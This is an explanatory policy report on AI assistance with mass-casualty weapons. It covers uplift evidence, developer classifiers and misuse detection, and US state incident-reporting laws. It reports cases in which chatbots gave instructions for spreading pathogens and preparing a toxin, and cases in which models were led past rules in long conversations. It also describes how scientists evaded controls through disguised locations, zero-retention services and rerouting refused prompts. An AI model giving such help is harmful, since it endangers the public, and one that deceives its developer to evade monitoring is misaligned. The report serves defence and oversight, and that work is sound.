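# Policy responses to AI assistance with mass-casualty weapons: reporting duties, government access to misuse data, and biosecurity rules for AI developers

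## What are these rules meant to prevent, and where can they act?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons do harm through toxic chemicals, disease-causing organisms or biological toxins, scattered radioactive material, and nuclear explosions. Treaties and criminal statutes have restricted them for decades. Now that AI systems can explain and plan advanced laboratory work, governments and AI companies are adding rules meant to keep those systems from helping anyone build such a weapon. Some rules cover what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, must report to an authority. Others cover suspicious customers, government access to records of misuse, or the sale of synthetic DNA. Many of the rules are still bills or proposals.

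These rules respond to the worry that more people could build mass-casualty weapons without a state's resources. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that biological capabilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new actors, partly because of AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation.

No single casualty figure defines a mass-casualty attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a method for testing how much a model helps non-specialists plan an attack, counts only scenarios with at least 100 casualties. A user who wants to poison one relative falls well below that threshold, although the same filters may flag him and the same staff may review his account. Biology gets most of the attention in this field, partly because a contagious agent can keep spreading after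 release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, notes that chemical risks have been tested less.

### How an AI system could help

A chatbot mainly supplies knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems can give detailed instructions, simplify procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors. Much of this information is already online, but a chatbot lets a novice find it faster and fit it to their own situation. It can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill usually learned in the laboratory. In one study cited in the report, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools such as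 the internet. How much uplift models give in practice is still disputed.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it carry out a series of actions as well as answer questions. Agents can now run specialised biological software and operate laboratory equipment for a user. They mainly remove the user's need to know how to use that software.

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, and produces designs. Researchers have already used one to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Many such designs fail when someone makes and tests them, so for now the models are most useful to people who already have a laboratory and know how to work in it. The tasks that chatbots and biological models can do also increasingly overlap. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes frontier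 models that are improving at protein redesign and at evading DNA-order screening, as well as at laboratory troubleshooting.

Experts disagree about whether AI assistance mostly helps novices or mostly speeds up people with training. The answer matters for policy because a rule that relies on spotting bad intent in a conversation will tend to miss a trained virologist, whose questions look like those of every other virologist. A novice may state his purpose outright.

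### From intent to attack

Analysts describe an attack as a chain of steps, each of which can fail. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides the chain into planning and design, done on a screen or in a notebook, and physical execution, in which someone obtains materials, handles them and releases the result. OpenAI uses five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing the agent in quantity), formulation and release. Other schemes have seven or eight. The number of stages matters little, and Batalis warns that real projects backtrack and repeat steps.

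Different AI systems could help at different stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses OpenAI's five stages and finds that language models help mostly with ideation and the informational side of magnification. Biological design tools could help enhance the agent during magnification, and AI-assisted laboratory automation could help with acquisition and formulation. The barriers to acquisition, formulation and release are mostly physical or a matter of manual skill.

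*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about one biological model, reports two opposing views on whether it matters if AI eases only the early steps. According to the paper, Peppin and colleagues hold that a biological tool adds meaningful risk only if it can affect the chain on its own. Sandberg and Nelson hold that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain.

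AI can multiply an attacker's chance of success, as Sandberg and Nelson argue, even if a hard physical step keeps that chance low, as the sceptics argue. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, so he succeeds one time in 32. If AI makes two of the steps certain, he succeeds one time in eight, which is four times as often. If one of the other three steps is a physical one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the same help still multiplies his chance of success by four, but only from one in 16,000 to one in 4,000. The steps may not be independent, however, since good troubleshooting advice could make the physical step easier too.

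The table places the main policy instruments on a simplified chain.

| Stage | What AI could contribute | Instruments that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and information | Explanations and summaries of published science | Model safeguards; customer checks before access; user reports |
| Planning and design | Draft protocols; new biological designs | Model safeguards; limits on access to biological models; user reports |
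| Materials | Help in finding suppliers | Screening of DNA orders and customers; registration of dangerous agents |
| Laboratory work | Troubleshooting; automation | Model safeguards; oversight of automated laboratories; registration of dangerous agents |
| Release | Logistical advice | Disease surveillance, tracing of the source and emergency response |

Model safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Customer checks, or know-your-customer (KYC) rules, require a company to verify who its customers are and sometimes why they want the service. Both work only while an attacker is using the developer's system. Controls on materials apply no matter what the attacker used to make a plan, which is why Batalis treats AI regulation as one tool among many and recommends safeguards at several steps.

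A developer's report that its safeguards have failed helps get them repaired, at that company and perhaps at others with the same weakness. It does not stop a particular attacker, so the table has no row for incident reports.

### How a developer sees misuse

A company that runs its model on its own servers can inspect what passes through them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Automated systems, including classifiers (smaller models that sort content by type), scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context, along with any pattern over time. They may dismiss the case, ban the user and any other accounts the user has, or escalate the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

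Classifiers can also act before the model answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological skills. A stricter classifier lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more students and doctors. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, then retrained the classifier in August 2026 and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

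A filter that checks one message at a time will miss a user who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, therefore lists monitoring of behaviour over time as a separate safeguard, but concedes that it is hard to do without invading privacy or flagging ordinary researchers. Such monitoring needs stored logs of prompts and answers, but some business customers buy "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no logs after answering. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on a private machine, cannot see how those copies are used.

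A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that a developer can trace suspicious use of its models but may be able to do little about it. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research was to take place at a military institute and would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The evidence suggested that the classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's investigators looked further and traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised its users' location, hid content behind a zero-retention service and passed refused prompts to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other laboratories and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic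 does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders can check little of its account.

Outsiders also cannot tell from published totals how often people seek help with a CBRN weapon. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, but these figures cover every kind of violation and Anthropic does not say how many involved weapons. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but it gives no breakdown either.

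### Incident reports and user reports

Two different kinds of document are called "reports" to the authorities. An incident report concerns a model or its safeguards. If outside testers show a developer that a certain style of request gets past its biology filter, the developer's notice to a government office would describe the flaw, its likely consequences and the repair, and it need not identify any customer. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed something similar for the United States, in which a central coordinator would receive evidence of dangerous model capabilities and pass the important cases to those who could prepare defences. Their proposal covers more than incidents, since a model can turn out to have a dangerous capability without anything having gone wrong.

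If OpenAI's reviewers conclude that a subscriber is about to attack someone, the company's user report to the police has to include his identity and what he wrote. A mistake can harm an innocent person, such as a novelist or a toxicologist, so user reports raise questions about privacy and police powers. Incident reports raise other problems, mainly protecting trade secrets and the risk of publicizing a flaw before the developer has fixed it.

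Confusing a duty to report incidents with a duty to report users leads people to expect the wrong results from a law. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, summarising an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI banned users who had sought information about biological weapons and poisons but did not notify the police in those cases. Under a duty to report incidents, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report when the model refused. If the model answered, OpenAI might have had to tell the government about the failure, but it could have done so without naming the user. Only a duty to report users would have required it to give the police users' names.

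Both kinds of report also need someone ready to receive them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, cyber defenders already have organised ways to share threat information, but government and industry have no established way to share information about biological threats.

### The law that was already there

International bans on biological and chemical weapons predate concerns about AI. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their development or possession. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them, and to destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The ban depends on purpose and quantity, so a vaccine laboratory may keep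 a dangerous organism that a weapons programme may not. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, imposes a similar ban on chemical weapons, including their use. Both conventions bind states, which must then pass laws covering the people and companies under their jurisdiction.

The U.S. Congress made biological weapons a crime in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, and declared that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. The central offence is in section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013). Anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. So does anyone who attempts or threatens to do so, or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do it. A lesser offence covers possessing agents of a type or in a quantity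 that no peaceful purpose justifies. Other sections of the same chapter (*Biological Weapons*, 2024) cover possession by restricted persons and the smallpox virus.

A user who plans an attack with a chatbot's help may therefore already be committing a crime, and his conversations could be evidence of it. The developer is less clearly liable, because Section 175 requires knowledge, and a company does not obviously have that knowledge when its model answers a stranger's question and no employee is aware of his purpose. The section also does not require companies to test their models, watch their users or report what they find.

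The select-agent rules regulate physical materials. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the US health and agriculture departments, every entity in the country that possesses, uses or transfers an organism or toxin on the government's list must register, regardless of who funds its research. Batalis observes that most other federal oversight of biological research covers only federally funded work. An AI developer that doesn't handle any listed organism or toxin doesn't have to register, even if its model can explain a great deal about them.

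## How much can AI help, and has anyone tried to use it?

The best public evidence on how much AI helps a beginner comes from an experiment that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half of them, chosen at random, could search the internet but could not use AI. The others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off.

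The participants, four in five of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and they had to choose their own supplies from an inventory that included unneeded items.

### What the novices achieved

The main test was whether someone could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval around that ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

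Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, many more than did. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They added this analysis post hoc because successes were so scarce, so it deserves less trust than the test they had registered in advance. The model estimates that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. If its assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times the chance without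 AI. The estimated probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%. These results are compatible with AI making no difference or doubling novices' chances, but they are very hard to reconcile with a fivefold effect, at least for these models and these users.

The estimate of 1.4 applies to one task at a time. For completing all three core tasks, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is lower than the nearly threefold gain that multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would suggest. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, the interval implies a success rate with AI of between just under 5% and about 15%.

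AI helped most clearly with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, so AI may have helped some people get further on tasks they never finished.

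The chat transcripts help explain why the gain was not larger. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A trained biologist might have caught the errors, but Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice often lacks the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or think of the next question. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

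The available models included o3, which had outscored most experts in the virology troubleshooting study. Evidently, a model's high score on written questions does not fully translate into help for a beginner doing laboratory work.

The trial may well understate what AI could do for some attackers. Participants had four hours' training in how to use the models, and they were novices, so the result doesn't show how much AI would speed up someone with a doctorate in virology. Specialised biological systems have also improved since. But the organisers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. An attacker would have to manage without this help, and would usually have to get past safety classifiers too. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a say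 in parts of the design but no authority over it.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities and employs one of the trial's senior authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, in the same range as leading biology benchmarks. Time is a greater constraint than cost, because the trial took four people more than a year and developers had already replaced the models by the time the results came out. METR expects later trials could be quicker.

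A larger effect in a future trial would not necessarily mean an equally large rise in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the experiment would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a guess, but it seems reasonable because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

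### What the developers say about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic treat the risk as more serious than the trial alone would justify, partly because they consider the worst a model could do, while the trial measured average effects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Under it, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A higher level, "Critical", includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat.

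In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as "High". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, reported the company's warning that the tool could help novices create biological threats. OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence of such help.

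Anthropic calls its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons of these kinds. CB-2 concerns groups with expert members and some resources, and novel weapons that could do far greater damage. In the system cards for its 2026 models, which describe each model's abilities and test results, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2.

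Anthropic has nevertheless become less sure how much its models could help experts. It says its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models, and it cites this uncertainty as its reason for putting stronger restrictions on Fable 5.

Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" are vague enough that evaluators could disagree about whether a gain of 1.4 times crosses the threshold. The companies mostly make that judgement themselves. Each wrote its own thresholds, runs or commissions most of the tests, and decides what the results mean.

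Outside experts help AI companies test models and develop safeguards. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes work with OpenAI to lay the groundwork for safeguards. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the *New York Times* that an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The newspaper also obtained conversations in which publicly available models described how to assemble and spread pathogens. Scientists who knew what to ask had produced these conversations as tests, so they show what an expert can extract from a model, not that anyone tried to build a weapon. Several of the experts thought a major attack was unlikely but expected AI to lower the barrier for people with scientific training.

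Outside testers who find a problem may have no say in a model's risk rating. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered its rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. If the report is right, the company could lower its own rating without anyone else's agreement.

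A capable model may still refuse to help, so developers also test its willingness. In evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons while operating a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic judged the overall risk low but not negligible. The finding shows that the models were sometimes willing to help with a harmful task, but doesn't measure how useful their help would have been.

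### Users who asked for poisons and weapons

Evidence that people try to use chatbots this way comes mostly from the companies' own records. On 25 July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025 (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026).

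Some of the other requests were plainly about weapons. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that in early 2026 ChatGPT gave instructions to users who asked how to spread a pathogen through the air and how to alter a virus so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine. It also told another user, who mentioned killing his parents, how to prepare a lethal toxin that international treaties ban.

OpenAI employees described the answers as patient and simple enough for a high-school student to follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", in the *Journal*'s words.

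Several things seem to have contributed to this. According to The Decoder, executives had told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that OpenAI had also discovered that ChatGPT could lose track of its rules in a long conversation, so a persistent user could sometimes get it to break them. OpenAI says its safeguards have since become "significantly stronger". The exchanges date from the months after the 2025 upgrade, so they are a poor guide to how the current model would answer.

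OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the police, and no federal law required it to. Its policy is to tell the police only about imminent and credible risks, which leaves much to a reviewer's judgment. In the toxin request, for example, a message about killing one's parents could be a joke, fiction or a real plan, and someone at the company has to decide which. Of the examples in the press, this request had the most explicit talk of killing but perhaps the fewest intended victims. If the user was serious, he was planning a murder on a scale far below a mass-casualty attack.

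The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret. It covers only users OpenAI knew about, so it leaves out anyone who hid their purpose well, and it probably includes people who were curious or wanted to see what the chatbot would say. Pearl reads the investigation as strongly implying that these were real users and not company testers, but they may not have had real plans. Claude, Gemini and Grok received similar requests, according to Mediafax, and people familiar with those exchanges could not tell whether they were serious attempts or tests of the chatbots. The press accounts do not connect any of the users to a finished weapon.

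An accurate answer also doesn't mean that the user could carry it out. The novices in Active Site's trial also had step-by-step instructions from capable models, and about one in twenty completed the core tasks. But that comparison applies only to the requests about viruses. Most of the users asked about poisons, which the trial did not test, and some poisons take far less skill to make. Pearl suspects that reliable books are still more dangerous than chatbots. He may be right about poisons, but neither the *Journal*'s investigation nor the trial compared the two as sources on them.

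The business magazine Inc. says that Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot to attack crowded areas of major cities with a toxin. It cites the *Indian Express* as reporting that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. This account is too indirect to be strong evidence. Even if it is accurate, a chat history can show that a suspect consulted a model without showing that he needed it.

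### Scientists behind disguised accounts

The users in the *Journal*'s examples mostly asked outright for what they wanted. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated. The five biological cases in its September 2026 report involve working scientists whose requests resembled ordinary research.

Two of the cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. One began with a blocked grant application for work at a military institute. Anthropic later found signs that the research had gone beyond a proposal. After the first bans, Claude was still helping to edit the project's written results, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

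In the other virus case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on an animal virus that could cause a pandemic if it began to spread easily between people. Classifiers blocked the subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so all of the work ran on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Claude helped with study design, data analysis and editing, which Anthropic rates as limited and mainly clerical help. Based on the labels on the data, Anthropic also thinks the group probably had physical samples of the virus. If so, the group already had much of what a chatbot cannot supply.

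The classifiers did much less in the remaining cases. A reseller was sharing one account among more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The proposal was to study how a family of dangerous viruses disables the body's defences. This would involve deleting a viral gene and confirming that the virus became weaker. Someone could use the same knowledge to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable those defences. The classifiers let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

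The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that could paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins under a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in the quarterly progress reports. Anthropic's classifier did not intervene in most of this work because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were experts working on new compounds.

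The trial suggests that novices have trouble recognising bad advice, so trained scientists are best placed to benefit from a model's help. They are also the users whose intent the classifier is least able to judge. Anthropic says that the help in its dual-use cases ranged from tidying documents to real acceleration of research, but it has not measured how much faster or better the scientists worked than they would have without Claude. Neither the trial nor these cases therefore provide a measure of how much AI helps experts.

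Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and none of the five cases includes a completed weapon. Disguising a location is weak evidence of bad intent, since a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to do it to use Claude for anything. A request to keep a toxin's identity vague is more suspicious, although a researcher might also do that to protect unpublished work. A scientist might also contribute to a weapons programme without intending to. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

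The formal ground for banning the accounts in the toxin and venom cases was also location, since the users had broken Anthropic's rule against access from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country would not have broken that rule, and the classifier would mostly not have blocked the work.

Anthropic chose the five cases from the most notable activity it had found, so they are a poor guide to how common such work is. In a broader search, it reviewed a month of use that it linked to institutions of hostile states and counted about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian work, though some could also have served harmful ends. Anthropic treats the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

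In its report, Anthropic says that its laboratory evaluations of the models "provide evidence of capability". It includes the cases because evaluations cannot show whether anyone would misuse that capability. Some press coverage confused the two, including CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, which quotes the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability".

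Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, drew a firmer conclusion from the disclosure, arguing in the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, so their researchers must not have these models. Anthropic did not name the countries in its five biological cases, so his argument depends on what he knows about those states from other sources. He and Anthropic both favor reserving the strongest biological capabilities for vetted users.

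## Which incidents must AI developers report in the United States?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report safety incidents to an authority, but in almost every case the duty begins only after someone has been hurt. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Federal law imposes no general duty to report, although a White House task force declared in October 2026 that reporting is not optional. No US law required Anthropic to disclose the scientists it found using disguised accounts, or OpenAI to disclose the users who asked ChatGPT for help with poisons and weapons.

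### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first, and the other two states adopted most of its definitions. It applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most biological AI models would fall outside this definition because it requires broad training data and general output. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to.

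Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

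SB 53 covers weapons mainly through its item on catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

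A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 15-day report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report does not have to name a user.

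New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's wording on harm, loss of control and deception also matches California's, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. For access to model weights, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the same condition of death or injury as California's law.

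New York requires a report within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and the deadline also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Hochul had proposed 15 days, with a report due only once an incident had definitely happened, but legislators negotiated the stricter terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets much the same rules. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

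The table sets out the three laws. For New York, the deadlines and confidentiality rules come from *New York S 8828*, by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, and the penalties come from BillTrack50. The distinction between who must report and who can be punished comes from Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
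|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that one occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
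| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
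| First yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

When the reporting period begins may matter more than how long it lasts. In California it begins when a company "discovers" an incident, so a company that suspects its model contributed to an attack could investigate for weeks first. In New York and Illinois, a well-founded suspicion is enough to start the period.

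The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act either, according to IRMI. A company might still worry about the publicity of a lawsuit, or about how a jury in another case would view its failure to report.

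None of the three laws requires a public count of reports before the yearly summaries begin. California's summaries will go to the legislature and the governor, omit companies' names, and cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The first summary could show no weapons incidents even if people tried to misuse a model, because attempts do not count as incidents.

### Four cases

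The definitions are so similar that the same four cases can test all of them.

**If a user asks for help with a weapon, the model refuses and the developer bans him, the developer has nothing to report.** However explicit the request was, nobody was harmed and the model worked as intended. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a user tells a chatbot that he will attack a crowd tomorrow, the company may well call the police, but these laws do not require it to.

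**If the model gives usable help but no one is hurt,** the developer still has nothing to report. SB 53's item on catastrophic risk requires actual harm. Its item on deception covers models that deceive their developer, not users who trick a model into answering. In early 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, ChatGPT told a user how to spread a pathogen through the air, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation. OpenAI did not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services unless someone was hurt as a result. A developer also would not have to report that outside testers had found a reliable way past its biology filter.

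**Someone steals the model's weights.** The developer must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, compared with 50 for catastrophic risk, but the developer would struggle to know when this has happened. A thief can run the model where the developer can't see it and can try to remove its safeguards. An early warning would let authorities look for the thief and prepare for misuse. Once someone is injured, the developer would probably learn of the connection to the stolen model from investigators, so its report would tell them what they already knew.

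**An attack causes deaths.** The developer probably has to report the attack if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, the model gave expert-level assistance that contributed materially, and the same information was not available elsewhere. Each of these conditions could be hard to establish. After an outbreak, investigators may need months to find out whether it was deliberate, and longer to find out which tools the attacker used. If the attacker used a service that keeps no logs, the developer may have no record of its own to check.

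The duty to report is less clear when an attacker tries to kill hundreds of people but kills ten. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk has not materialised, because 50 or fewer people were killed or badly hurt. On a looser reading, the incident would count if the danger that led to the deaths was catastrophic, even if few people died. The strict reading seems closer to the law's wording, though a cautious company would report anyway. Neither reading would cover a man who used a chatbot to poison his parents.

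The harm requirement fits poorly with the reasons legislators gave for their laws. The California Legislature found that timely reporting lets the government respond if a model develops advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding. A capability can pose a threat long before it has killed anyone, yet developers do not have to report it as an incident until it has. Lawmakers made an exception for a model that deceives its developer, which is reportable before any injury, and they could have done the same for a model that gives weapons advice.

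Other provisions in the state laws could reveal some of this information. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks of using its models internally. These summaries may show that a model has become good at biology, but they are less likely to show that a filter recently failed.

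Some employees may report dangers that their employer has no duty to report. In California and Illinois, staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks may tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has happened. For example, if one of these employees thought a broken filter was that dangerous, they could report it, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. This kind of reporting depends on an employee being willing to come forward.

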